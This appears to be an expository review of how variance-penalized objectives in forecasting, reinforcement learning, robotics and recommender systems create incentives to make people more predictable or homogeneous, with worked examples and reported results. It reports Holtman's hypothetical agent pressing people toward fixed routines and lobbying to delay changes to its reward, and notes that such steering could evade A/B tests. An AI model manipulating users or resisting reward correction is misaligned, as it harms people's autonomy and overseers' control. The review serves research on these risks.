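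A forecaster could alternate at random between 50% and a figure very slightly above it. These forecasts would be calibrated, meaning that events occur about as often as forecast. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however people respond, which answers Morgenstern's objection. But in this example the calibrated forecasts explain none of the variation in what people do, and the forecaster could get a lower error by pushing everyone toward the same outcome.

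Since everyone receives the same forecast, either of the best forecasts makes people nearly unanimous. Perdomo notes that the construction also works when each kind of person has a separate response. The best forecasts could then send some people to 0 and others to 1. The example proves only that such cases exist, and few real audiences would follow a forecast to within one percentage point.

Squared error can also be equally low whichever extreme people move to. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. The forecast influences whether readers withdraw their money. In their formula, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% makes the probability of a run equal to the forecast. The expected squared errors of these three accurate forecasts are 0.09,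 0.24 and 0.09, so a forecaster that chooses among them to minimize error has no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance. If it can also give inaccurate forecasts, it minimizes error by forecasting that a run is certain, which makes a run 94.6% likely and gives an expected squared error of 0.054.

Proper scoring rules, such as squared error, reward forecasters most for reporting what they believe, provided that the forecast can't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when forecasts do affect the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, under fairly mild assumptions. In their simulations with a version of squared error, the best-scoring forecasts were often off by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) likewise proves that the classical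 rules generally fail to elicit correct forecasts in this setting.

How a forecaster would distort a forecast depends on how people respond to it. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, compares two cases. If an event's probability moves toward the forecast, the forecaster gains by exaggerating, for example by predicting more than 70% for an event that would otherwise have a 70% chance. But a near-certain election forecast may lead the favorite's supporters to stay home, making the result less certain. The forecaster then gains by understating the favorite's chances. Both distortions keep the event's probability further from 50% than an honest forecast would.

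### One prediction for everyone, or one for each person

As with the extraversion ratings, whether a system gains from making people alike depends on whether it forecasts them together or separately. For a yes-or-no case, suppose two people click on an item with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and a system can change its average squared error by changing those probabilities.

| Click probabilities | Error with a separate prediction for each person | Error with one prediction for both |
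|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 (at the start) | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With separate predictions, the error for each person is p(1 − p). Moving the two people to 0.1 and 0.9 lowers each person's error from 0.21 to 0.09, and so does moving both to 0.9. The error falls when each person becomes more predictable, whether or not the two end up alike.

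With a single prediction, the best choice is the average of the two probabilities, m, which gives an error of m(1 − m). Moving the two people to 0.1 and 0.9 makes both more regular but leaves m at 0.5, so the error stays at 0.25. Moving both to 0.9 lowers it to 0.09. Minimizing error with a single prediction therefore favors making people alike, while minimizing it with personalized predictions favors making each person more regular in any direction.

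In the last row of the table, two people both click half the time. Their probabilities are identical, but neither predictor does better than at the start, and the personalized one does worse. For yes-or-no behavior, a coarse predictor does better when nearly everyone gives the same answer, whereas for quantities such as appointment length, bringing people's averages together lowers a shared forecast's error whatever value they converge on.

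The outcome also depends on how hard it is to change people's behavior. Moving two people from click rates of 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.1 and 0.9 requires a change of 0.2 for each, while moving both to 0.9 requires a change of 0.6 for the first. If larger changes are harder to bring about, a personalized system would reinforce each person's existing habits, as happened at the optimum with the two groups of users. Russell makes a similar claim about recommender systems, which Shmueli and Tafti quote. He argues that people with more extreme political views are easier to predict, so a system gains by making users more extreme, which could happen in either direction. But if the only available tool is a notification that raises everyone's click rate, even a personalized system would push both people to 0.9.

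### Why training on past data doesn't directly reward steering

A model trained on past data can't lower its error by changing that data. Ordinary training therefore minimizes the learning term but not the steering term. Regular retraining doesn't change this, because each round takes the latest data as fixed. In the two-group example, repeated retraining stops at a risk of 0.179, above the optimum of 0.170.

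Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk. They argue that a learner has to anticipate how people will respond to its predictions in order to find the optimum.

Retraining can still change people. After the first model in the two-group example, the more active group clicks 75% of the time. The next model, trained on those clicks, predicts 75%, which raises the rate to 76.25%. Further retraining raises it until it levels off near 76.7%. The other group's rate falls by the same amounts. This feedback loop makes both groups more predictable, although no step rewards steering them.

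But a firm that chooses between models by trying them on users could unintentionally reward models that make users easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues list randomized experiments and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a product, among the ways to optimize performative risk. Suppose a company tests ten recommenders and keeps the one with the lowest prediction error after a month. A recommender can win because it predicts well or because it has made its users easier to predict, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) warns more generally that a change to the learning algorithm or training regime can expose a previously hidden incentive to change users.

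These results establish an incentive under stated assumptions, but none shows that a firm has acted on it. Shmueli and Tafti write that they do not aim to offer new evidence about what platforms do. Many companies select models for revenue or viewing time instead of prediction error. At those companies, steering would move people toward whatever raises revenue or viewing time, which may or may not make people more predictable.

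Outsiders would find it hard to detect the predict-then-modify procedure if a platform used it. An insurer or advertiser might run its own A/B test on the platform, but random assignment would spread the modified users evenly across both versions. Shmueli and Tafti point out that the effect of the modification would then cancel out in the comparison. The test would probably show nothing unusual.

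## Reinforcement learning agents penalized for variance

A reinforcement learning agent, unlike a predictor trained on past data, learns from what happens after its own actions, so changing people can raise its score. If an action makes people steadier and the objective penalizes variance, training tends to make that action more common.

The standard objective of this kind is

J = E[G] − β·Var(G)

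This is the invoicing assistant's score, average − λ × variance, applied to the return G, with β (beta) in place of λ. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as extending Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory, in which an investor weighs expected gains against their variance, to decisions made in sequence.

Panda and colleagues mention investment, driving, clinical decisions and electricity grids as areas where consistent results matter as much as good averages. They also describe a factory controller that achieves high average quality but occasionally pushes the process into an unstable state and damages equipment. Jain, Patil and colleagues (2021) mention robotics as another such area in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic*.

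The penalty also counts unusually good outcomes against the agent. Suppose a colleague's work earns the agent 10 points on nine days out of ten and 20 points on the tenth. The average is 11 and the variance is 9. If the colleague never had an exceptional day, the average would be 10 and the variance 0. If each day is an episode, the agent scores higher without the exceptional days when β exceeds 1/9.

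### How an agent optimizes the objective

An actor-critic agent has two parts. The actor picks actions, and the critic estimates Q(s, a), the average return that follows action a in situation s. Training makes the actor choose actions with high estimates more often. A variance-penalized actor-critic scores each action by

Q(s, a) − β·V(s, a)

where V(s, a) estimates how much the return varies after that action.

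Jain and colleagues train a second critic to learn V. It uses the rule

V(s, a) = average of [δ² + γ²·V(next situation, next action)]

Here δ is the gap between the critic's old estimate of the return and its new one once the reward at the next step is known. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The variance of the remaining return is therefore δ² plus the discounted variance of everything after that step.

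Panda and colleagues drop the second critic. One version of their method tracks how much the critic's estimates have fluctuated around their running average. Another keeps ten copies of the estimates, trains each copy on a random half of the agent's experience, and measures how much the copies disagree. In both versions, a cap keeps the penalty from overwhelming the reward early in training.

The method was tested on a grid with a "frozen" region in the middle. Squares there give random rewards that average zero, and reaching the goal gives 50 points. An agent without a penalty walks through the region, because the random rewards don't affect its average return. Penalized agents took a longer route around it. In a simpler version without a separate actor, a penalty of β = 0.1 reduced the variance of the return from about 3,000 to about 500, while the average return stayed about the same.

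The researchers also simulated a production line for superconducting wire, using 58,240 sensor readings from a real one. The wire's quality depends on its critical current, which is the most current it can carry without loss. At β = 0.01, the standard deviation of the critical current fell from 55.4 to 14.1 amperes, and its average fell from 339.7 to 318.3. A stronger penalty didn't always make the process steadier, since the standard deviation was 21.3 amperes at β = 1.

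In the grid, the agent could go around the frozen region but couldn't thaw it. An agent that can't influence the people it works with may likewise avoid the irregular ones, for instance by sending less work to a bookkeeper who approves invoices in bursts.

The estimates in Panda and colleagues' method may also differ from the true variance of the return. Their convergence proof requires only that the estimates stay within bounds, and they note that the resulting policy may differ from the one the true variance would produce. Disagreement among copies tends to shrink as data accumulates, so the version that uses it partly penalizes uncertainty. An agent trained this way would favor dealing with people whose behavior it has seen often.

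An agent may also miss a way of steering people that would improve its score. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth and Fu, 2018) reports that finding the best policy for a mean-variance objective is NP-hard, even if the agent has a complete model of its environment. This means no known method solves every large case efficiently. Practical algorithms look for a policy that small changes can't improve, which may be far from the best one.

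### Whole returns, single steps and different people

Prashanth and Fu distinguish the variance of the whole return from per-period variance, which measures how far each step's result strays from the average. The choice between them affects which behaviors the penalty discourages.

Suppose an assistant earns one point for each invoice a bookkeeper approves, and an episode is a four-day week. The three bookkeepers described below each average 10 approvals a day. The example ignores discounting.

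| Approvals per day | Variance of a single day | Variance of the weekly total | J for the week at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between 8 and 12 | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| 8 or 12 at random each day | 4 | 16 | 38.4 |
| 8 every day or 12 every day, at random each week | 4 | 64 | 33.6 |

A penalty on the variance of the whole return gives the assistant no reason to change the bookkeeper who alternates, because her high days offset her low ones. The penalty is largest for the bookkeeper whose pace changes from week to week but stays the same within each week. A per-step penalty is the same for all three, so the assistant would gain equally by getting any of them to approve exactly 10 a day. Panda and colleagues note that per-step variance is easier to calculate, so a designer might choose to penalize it for convenience, even though this creates stricter pressure toward routine.

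As with forecasts, the agent also gains by making people alike only if it doesn't treat them separately. Jain and colleagues calculate the variance separately for each starting situation and action, then average the results, so differences between people don't add to the penalty if the starting situation identifies the person.

### Holtman's argument about people

Holtman considers a hypothetical agent with general intelligence that runs a car factory. Its reward rises with the number of cars built, but it receives a penalty if the expected standard deviation of that number is too high.

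Such a penalty has two effects that its designers would probably welcome. The agent has a reason to gather more information, because better information makes its estimates more certain. It also has less reason to gamble on investments that would raise average production but make actual production very unpredictable.

The penalty also gives the agent a reason to press people to become more predictable, since much of what could disturb production depends on what people do. If the agent can't predict whether a supplier's staff will work on Friday, it could reduce its uncertainty by getting them to commit to a fixed schedule. Holtman expects this pressure to cover every human activity that could affect the agent, except what people enter at the input terminal that lets them change its reward. The agent is designed to be indifferent to those inputs.

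Holtman points out that safety engineers already make people more predictable. Road designers, for example, use both obvious and subtle signals to make drivers more predictable, and drivers benefit because each can rely on the others to stay in their lanes. Holtman sees a danger that an agent might unexpectedly apply so much pressure that it threatens people's freedom or dignity. People could then use the input terminal to change the penalty, but they would first have to notice the pressure, which could be hard if it came through default settings or small delays.

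Holtman argues this briefly, without a proof or an experiment. The paper's simulations test whether an agent lobbies people to delay a change to its reward, which is a different problem.

### Leaving people free, constraining them or asking them

An agent's incentive to gather information can compete with its incentive to constrain people. Suppose an agent that plans its work around one person can leave them free, constrain them to a fixed routine, or ask about their plans and work around the answer. Asking takes some time, but in this example it reduces the variance as much as constraint does.

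| Option | Average return | Variance | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.25 | J at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the person free | 10 | 4 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Constrain them | 9 | 1 | 8.9 | 8.75 | 8.5 |
| Ask first | 9.5 | 1 | 9.4 | 9.25 | 9.0 |

If the agent can't ask, it does better by constraining the person than by leaving them free when 9 − β is greater than 10 − 4β, so when β exceeds 1/3. If it can ask, asking beats constraint by half a point at every β, and beats leaving the person free when β exceeds 1/6. If the penalty is on the standard deviation, as in Holtman's factory, constraint beats freedom when β exceeds 1 and asking beats freedom when β exceeds 1/2, but asking still beats constraint at every β.

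The danger is variation that asking can't resolve. People can say that they plan to take Friday off, but not that they will fall ill or change their minds. If asking leaves a variance of 2 instead of 1, asking scores 9.5 − 2β. The agent leaves the person free when β is below 1/4, asks when β is between 1/4 and 1/2, and constrains them when β is higher. If asking leaves a variance of more than 2.5, asking is never the best option, and the agent constrains the person once β exceeds 1/3.

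An answer to the agent's question immediately reduces Holtman's penalty, which measures the agent's uncertainty. It reduces a penalty on the variance of the return only if the agent can act on the answer, for example by arranging cover for Friday.

### Agents that seek familiar situations

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) introduced surprise-minimizing reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for ending up in familiar situations instead of penalizing its return. The agent keeps a running estimate, p, of how likely each situation is, given what it has seen so far in the episode. At each step, its reward is log p(s), which is higher when the new situation s is more familiar.

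If p is a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, this reward equals a constant minus

log σ + (s − μ)²/(2σ²)

The agent therefore loses reward when an observation is far from the average, and when past observations are widely spread. With μ = 10 and σ = 2, a value of 12 gives 0.5 less reward than a value of 10, and a value of 14 gives 2 less than a value of 10. The penalty applies to variation in whatever the agent observes, including people's behavior if it observes that.

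Berseth and colleagues designed the method for environments that become disordered unless the agent acts. They give the example of a robot that builds a shelter, which exposes it to unfamiliar situations at first but later protects it from changing weather. Without any reward for the task itself, their agents learned to clear rows in Tetris, keep a simulated humanoid from falling, and dodge or shoot enemies in the video game Doom. In a maze, an agent escaped to a room that its pursuers couldn't enter. The agents reduced surprise by tidying up, running away or attacking its source, but none of the tasks involved changing a person's habits.

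*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to human habits, though only in simulation. An agent sets hourly electricity prices for office workers, who shift their energy use to cheaper hours. It earns a reward for lowering the cost of energy, plus a weighted SMiRL reward. Since the agent observes the workers' hourly use, the SMiRL reward is higher when each day resembles earlier days. The researchers write that minimizing surprise here is equivalent to minimizing day-to-day changes in people's energy use. They consider this good for the workers, who can form habits in a stable system instead of trying to understand an unstable one.

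With a weight of 0.12 on the SMiRL reward, energy use was steadier throughout training, and the agent reached its best energy reward after about 50,000 steps, compared with 110,000 without the SMiRL reward. A weight of 0.01 made no clear difference, and weights of 0.25 or more led to worse energy rewards than no SMiRL reward. Some of the extra steadiness may have come from the agent setting more regular prices, because workers who respond to prices behave more regularly when prices do not vary as much.

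Both agents moved consumption into the hours just before the expensive period. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting peaks would be bad for the grid if many buildings did the same. As with the electric cars in Alberta, each building's use could be cheap and regular while the buildings' combined use became harder to supply. The reward in the simulation didn't account for this effect on the grid.

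### Rewarding a partner's stability

In *SMiRL*, the reward depends on everything the agent observes. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (Wang, Shih and colleagues, 2021) tests a reward for keeping a partner's strategy constant, which is closer to the pressure Holtman describes. The aim is to make learning easier, because a robot struggles to find a good response to a partner who keeps changing. In the paper's example, a volleyball falls between two players. If one player clearly steps back, the other learns to go for the ball, and the two no longer have to guess.

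In their method, Stable Influencing of Latent Intent (SILI), a robot and a partner meet repeatedly. The partner usually keeps one strategy during a meeting and may change it before the next, depending on what the robot did. The robot can't see the strategy, so a neural network predicts it from the previous meeting. A second network uses this prediction to forecast what the robot will observe and what reward it will get, and the two networks train together to make those forecasts accurate. The robot's total reward is

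(1 − β)·task reward + β·stability reward

The stability reward is the negative of the distance between the last two predicted strategies. In most of the tasks, this distance is 0 if the strategies match and 1 if they differ. Here β is stability's share of the total reward, unlike the coefficient on variance in J. At β = 0 the reward depends only on the task, and at β = 1 only on stability. Wang and colleagues used 0.5.

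They tested SILI on seven simulated tasks. In each, they programmed the partner with a rule that let the robot keep the partner's strategy fixed.

| Task | What the robot has to do | What keeps the partner's strategy fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Circle with 3 positions | Get close to a partner hidden on a circle | The robot finishes outside the circle |
| Circle with 8 positions | The same, with more hiding places | The same |
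| Continuous circle | The same, with infinitely many hiding places | The same |
| Unequal circle | The same, but the nearest hiding places are unstable | The robot goes to a stable one farther away |
| Driving | Pass a slower car without a collision | The robot moves into the left lane early |
| Robot arm | Reach the object that the partner has chosen | The arm finishes above a set height |
| Speaker and listener | Reach a goal that the partner names in a code | The robot makes a detour past the speaker |

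Wang and colleagues compared SILI with five alternatives. An "oracle" had access to the partner's true strategy. LILI modeled the partner's strategy and how the robot could influence it, but had no reward for stability. The other three were a robot rewarded only for stability, a standard algorithm with no model of the partner, and SMiRL.

SILI came close to or exceeded the oracle's task reward in all seven tasks, and clearly beat the other methods. In the driving task, it was the only method that learned to avoid every collision. It passed on the left early enough for the slower car to settle into moving right.

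In the speaker-and-listener task, SILI beat the oracle. The speaker changes its code unless the robot passes nearby, and the oracle's ability to see the current code doesn't help until it has learned what the code means. SILI learned to detour past the speaker after about 250 meetings, and then learned the code. LILI found the detour after about 1,250 meetings but stopped making it because it lowered the task reward at first. The robot rewarded only for stability kept the code fixed but didn't pursue the goal. LILI could have earned more task reward by stabilizing the speaker, but it didn't learn to do so without the extra reward for stability.

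The result was different for the circle with three positions and the robot arm, where the oracle did as well as SILI without needing to stabilize the partner. A robot that knows where its partner is can just go there. This supports the distinction between asking and constraining. The robot has no need to control its partner if information about the partner is enough to complete the task, but it may need to if that information is hard to use.

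The researchers varied β on the circle with three positions. The robot learned to stabilize its partner at values of 0.4 and above, and earned the most task reward between 0.4 and 0.8. SMiRL often failed to stabilize partners. A partner who keeps switching among a few strategies can count as familiar under SMiRL, because the robot has seen each strategy before, whereas SILI's reward penalizes every switch.

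SILI's stability reward compares a partner's strategy only with that partner's own previous strategy, so stabilized partners need not resemble one another. In the speaker-and-listener task, two speakers could settle on different codes and their robots would receive the same stability reward. In the driving task, however, the robot can stabilize the other car's strategy only by establishing the convention that faster cars pass on the left, so stabilizing many drivers would also make them more alike.

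These partners were programs designed with rules that made them easy to stabilize. Wang and colleagues note that stabilizing a partner isn't always possible, and they left experiments with people to future work. They suggest that stabilizing a person's strategy could help a robot learn much faster.

### Robots with human partners

Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022), in *RILI*, tested SILI with people. A robot arm pushed four colored blocks toward a participant, who stacked them into a tower. The robot earned the most reward when the colors were in a particular order, which the participants didn't know. It could influence the order only by varying how far it pushed each block. Each of the 18 participants built 35 towers, with either SILI or the researchers' own method, RILI, controlling the robot.

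SILI's rewards fluctuated. It often left all four blocks at about the same distance, and people then stacked them at random. RILI uses several past rounds to infer how its current partner reacts, and it adapts when the partner changes. It spaced the blocks out so that people took the nearest one first, and within 35 rounds it had learned to get the tower it was rewarded for.

SILI's failure doesn't show that people resist stabilizing. Its model assumes that a partner always reacts the same way, but participants reacted differently from each other and sometimes inconsistently. The researchers had also told participants which stacking rule to follow, for example to build from the top down, so the test measured influence on people whose habits were partly assigned. RILI succeeded, which shows that a robot can steer what people produce without being rewarded for stability. If such a robot sought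 the same tower from everyone, their towers would become alike even though their stacking rules differed.

In a follow-up, *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey (2022) simulated partners who occasionally changed how they reacted to the robot. Some cycled through their strategies whatever the robot did, so no action could have stabilized them. SILI did little better than an algorithm with no model of its partner, while RILI did nearly as well as an oracle. Parekh and Losey then left SILI out of their experiments with people, partly because it aims to keep a partner's strategy constant and their tasks required changing strategies. In one experiment, 22 people played tag with a virtual robot, choosing where to hide while the robot tried to learn their patterns. Players of tag gain from being unpredictable, but RILI caught them more often than LILI did.

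*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) examines whether robots can keep influencing people who adapt to them. In a driving study where participants met a robot 30 times, the new method earned the robot more reward than earlier approaches. Participants also rated some robots as easier to anticipate than others, and the paper interprets a low rating as a sign that a robot could keep its influence. In this situation, a robot may gain by being less predictable itself.

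*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) compares three controllers for merging a robot car into a lane. One yielded openly, and participants learned to exploit this to get ahead. Another forced its way in, and a third switched between the two approaches. Median trust was 5 for the yielding controller, 3 for the switching one and 2 for the forceful one. Participants also felt less comfortable with the last two.

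Neither driving study tests a variance penalty, but *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* measures a loss of trust that such a penalty would leave out. An objective that counted only the robot's progress through traffic would favor the controllers that people trusted less.

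## Simulated recommender systems

The robot in the block-stacking experiment worked with one person at a time. A recommender system recommends items from a single catalog to thousands of people, so a penalty in its objective can affect how similar their choices are.

Testing a penalty on real users is slow, and a bad version may drive them away, so researchers often simulate users whose reactions come from recorded behavior or a formula. Some of these experiments vary a penalty directly, while others have no penalty and show how much homogenization a feedback loop produces by itself.

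### Why recommenders penalize uncertainty

Letting an untrained agent learn by trial and error on a video platform would annoy a lot of people, so platforms use offline reinforcement learning, which trains the agent only on logs of past recommendations and people's responses.

An offline agent can't check its estimates. Suppose it estimates the average share of a video that people watch in each category, and single viewings have a standard deviation of 0.4. An average over n viewings is then typically off by 0.4/√n, which is 0.02 after 400 viewings and 0.2 after four. Cooking videos have 400 viewings and an estimate of 0.80. The catalog also has 20 rare categories with four viewings each, where the true average is only 0.50. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of those 20 estimates will be about 0.87 by chance. An agent that relies only on these estimates will recommend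 that category over cooking.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason not to pick the option with the best average in the logs. The usual remedy is an uncertainty penalty, which lowers an estimate more when there is less data behind it. If the agent subtracts one typical error from each estimate, cooking scores 0.78 and the lucky category scores 0.67.

But suppose that one rare category, pottery, has a correct estimate of 0.90. It has only four viewings, so its score falls to 0.70 and cooking again has the highest score. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes as a drawback that the agent avoids options with little data, even if their true value is high. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), such an agent stays within the distribution of its data. For a recommender, those data are what people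 watched in the past, which depended partly on what an earlier recommender showed them.

An uncertainty penalty shrinks as data accumulate, whereas a penalty on the variance of the return remains as long as outcomes vary.

### An experiment that varies the penalty

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, tested what such a penalty does to recommendations. Their agent learns from a modified reward:

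modified reward = r̂(s, a) − λ·p(s, a)

Here, s summarizes what a user has recently watched and how they responded, a is the video to recommend, r̂ is the predicted response, and p is the penalty. As in the invoicing example, λ sets the weight on the penalty.

To calculate the penalty p, Gao and colleagues train several models that each predict a response and its variance, then take the largest predicted variance. A model may predict a high variance because its training data included few similar cases, or because people's responses differ. The penalty is therefore partly a variance penalty in the sense used so far. If viewers with the same recorded characteristics either love a video or abandon it, the penalty lowers the video's reward however much data the system has.

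The researchers suspected that the penalty would produce a Matthew effect, in which popular items gain exposure and unpopular ones lose it. They measured this with majority category domination, the share of recommendations that come from the most popular categories. They defined the most popular categories as those that together cover 80% of the items in the training data.

The simulated users were based on two datasets from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. In KuaiRec, 1,411 people watched nearly all of 3,327 videos, so the researchers could look up how each person responded to almost any recommendation. The reward is viewing time divided by the video's length. In KuaiRand, the app inserted random videos into the feeds of 27,285 people, and the researchers used the responses to estimate how people would respond to videos they weren't shown. The reward for this dataset is a click.

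On KuaiRec, raising λ increased the reward per video, so the agent was choosing videos that people watched for longer. Raising λ also increased majority category domination.

Gao and colleagues then compared three agents that use the same model of users. MBPO has no uncertainty penalty, MOPO has one, and DORL, their own method, adds a term that favors variety.

| Dataset and agent | Reward per video | Videos per session | Total reward | Majority category domination |
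|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec, MBPO | 0.770 | 15.6 | 12.0 | 36.2% |
| KuaiRec, MOPO | 0.892 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 47.9% |
| KuaiRec, DORL | 0.767 | 26.7 | 20.5 | 37.9% |
| KuaiRand, MBPO | 0.431 | 25.3 | 10.9 | 30.6% |
| KuaiRand, MOPO | 0.437 | 25.0 | 10.9 | 34.3% |
| KuaiRand, DORL | 0.428 | 27.6 | 11.9 | 29.6% |

The penalty raised the dominant categories' share of recommendations by about 12 percentage points on KuaiRec and by less than 4 on KuaiRand. The KuaiRand increase is about as large as the spread reported around each figure. Even the highest share, 47.9%, is well below the 80% of training items that these categories cover, so none of the agents came close to showing only popular material.

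The experiment also covers only one round of the feedback loop, because the agents trained on fixed logs and were not retrained on the sessions they produced. If a platform retrained its agents this way, the dominant categories would gain more data and the rare ones would stay uncertain, so the gap could widen.

### The entropy term

DORL's reward has a second adjustment:

modified reward = r̂ − λ₁·P_U + λ₂·P_E

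P_U is the uncertainty penalty. P_E is the entropy of what the earlier recommender showed next in the same situation, minus the logarithm of the number of items. Entropy measures how evenly a set of choices is spread, so P_E is zero if the earlier recommender chose evenly among all items and negative otherwise.

To estimate it, Gao and colleagues take the last few videos a user saw, search everyone's logs for the same combination in any order, and count how often each video came next. The entropy is 0 if the same video always followed, and log 8, or about 2.08, if eight videos followed equally often. They repeat this for combinations of different lengths, add up the results and rescale them.

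P_E depends only on the user's current situation, not on which video the agent recommends now. But because the agent maximizes long-term reward, P_E indirectly steers it toward videos that lead to situations where past recommendations were varied. In those situations, the logs also contain more information about what people like.

Larger values of λ₂ lengthened sessions and reduced majority category domination. On KuaiRec, the full method removed most of the increase in domination that came with the penalty, leaving it slightly above the level without any penalty. The researchers tuned λ₂ separately for each dataset, choosing 5 for KuaiRec and 0.05 for KuaiRand, so a designer can't simply copy a value from one platform to another.

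### Simulated users who leave when categories repeat

DORL's higher total reward depends on a rule the researchers built into the simulation. A session ends as soon as a category repeats within a window of four recommendations, or after 30 videos. An agent that varies its categories therefore gets longer sessions, which add up to more reward.

DORL's whole advantage on KuaiRec came from longer sessions, since its reward per video was slightly lower than MBPO's and well below MOPO's. If each agent kept its reward per video but every session lasted 30 videos, MOPO's total reward would be about 26.8 and DORL's about 23.0. Gao and colleagues also varied the window and found that other agents could beat DORL when it was one recommendation, but DORL beat them all when it was longer than three.

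The rule has some basis in behavior. In large logs from Kuaishou and the music service Last.fm, people who saw or heard more repetition on a given day were less likely to return the next day, even among people with similar levels of activity. This correlation doesn't establish that repetition kept people away, and it isn't evidence that anyone leaves at the first repeated category.

The rule also penalizes repeated categories rather than popular ones. If each video belongs to a single category, an agent could rotate through KuaiRec's 12 dominant categories and never repeat one within four videos. Majority category domination would then be 100%, and the simulated users would stay to the end.

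### Later versions of the method

Several later methods use the same datasets and quit rule. *ROLeR* (2024) predicts a user's response by averaging the responses of the most similar users, and reduces the prediction when those users aren't very similar. This penalty is the same for every video a given person might see, so it doesn't favor popular videos over rare ones. The penalty is larger for unusual users, so their predicted responses count for less relative to the entropy term.

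In *DARLR*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) use a second agent to choose the reference users, and keep updating the predictions and the penalty during training. Their penalty is larger when a prediction has just changed a lot and the reference users are not representative. They also trained an agent on the true responses, which a real platform wouldn't have, to see how well one could do with perfect information.

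| Agent | KuaiRec total reward | KuaiRec domination | KuaiRand total reward | KuaiRand domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 11.4 | 47.9% | 10.9 | 34.3% |
| DORL | 20.5 | 37.9% | 11.9 | 29.6% |
| ROLeR | 33.2 | 44.4% | 13.5 | 40.5% |
| DARLR | 35.2 | 48.7% | 13.8 | 41.8% |
| Trained on true responses | 36.7 | 55.9% | 14.4 | 41.1% |

The agent with perfect information recommended the dominant categories more often than MOPO did on both datasets. Popular categories are often popular because people like them, so recommending them often isn't necessarily a fault. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat majority category domination as something to keep within a reasonable range, not to minimize. This makes the original result harder to interpret, because MOPO's penalty steered the agent away from both bad guesses and rare categories that people would have enjoyed, and the domination figure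 doesn't separate the two effects.

*Reward Balancing Revisited* (Shu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) estimates uncertainty as the variance among many predictions for the same case. It subtracts this variance from the reward and adds two diversity terms. One is DORL's entropy term, with a weight that falls from full to half over a session. The other uses videos drawn at random from the whole session instead of only the most recent ones. Without the diversity terms, total reward on KuaiRand fell from 14.1 to 11.3 and sessions became shorter, as one would expect under the quit rule.

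These papers don't independently replicate the effect of the penalty. Their figures for MBPO, MOPO and DORL, including the reported spreads, match those of Gao and colleagues to the last decimal place they share, so the figures were probably copied rather than produced by running the agents again.

An agent may also favor popular items when its objective doesn't penalize variance. In *Fairness Begins with State*, Lu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that the data mislead agents into recommending "safe" popular videos. They report that a video's exposure explains over 85% of the variation in its reward in the Kuaishou data. However, they measure exposure by how many people were shown a video and reward by how many played it. A video shown to 1,000 people will usually get more plays than one shown to ten, even if people like both equally, so much of this correlation is automatic.

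Their experiment is stronger evidence. They kept an agent's policy and reward function unchanged but removed popularity-related noise from its description of each user. On KuaiRec, a measure of unequal exposure improved by 88%, and sessions became 18.4% longer. Some of the unequal exposure therefore came from how the system represented users rather than from its reward function.

### A feedback loop without a penalty

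In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) asked how much homogenization comes from retraining alone. They simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items appeared and every user picked one item they hadn't picked before.

A simulated user picks the item with the highest value of

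(position in the list)^−0.8 × (how much the user expects to like the item)

Users know their own tastes well, since their expectations capture 98% of an item's value on average. But they also give a lot of weight to position, so an item in tenth place has to be worth about 6.3 times as much to them as the top item before they will pick it.

Chaney and colleagues compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an "ideal" one based on everyone's true tastes. None of them had a variance or uncertainty penalty. The ideal recommender is a useful baseline because people with similar tastes will make similar choices even if nothing pushes them together. For each recommender, they paired each user with the person it rated most similar, measured the overlap between the two users' choices, and subtracted the overlap for the same pair under the ideal recommender.

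When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, users became slightly more alike than the ideal and then drifted back. When they retrained at every step, all the recommenders except the random one made users more alike than the ideal. This difference from the ideal grew with more rounds of retraining, but users did not get items they liked more.

Randomly paired users became more alike, which showed that the whole population was converging. The convergence was strongest under the recommender that shows everyone the most popular items and weakest under the one that matches items' attributes to each user's interests. Users whose behavior converged most with their nearest neighbor's also tended to get less value from their choices. Chaney and colleagues suggest that the systems may represent people with minority tastes poorly and push them toward choices that suit others.

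### Simulated shoppers and listeners

Barlacchi and colleagues based their Amazon and Last.fm simulations on real records, whereas Chaney and colleagues used invented tastes. After filtering, the Amazon data cover 1,021 shoppers and 1,448 items, and the Last.fm data cover 366 listeners and 9,254 artists. Each simulation uses the first six months of records to set up the recommender and the simulated users, then runs for two years. Each simulated user makes as many choices each day as the corresponding real person did.

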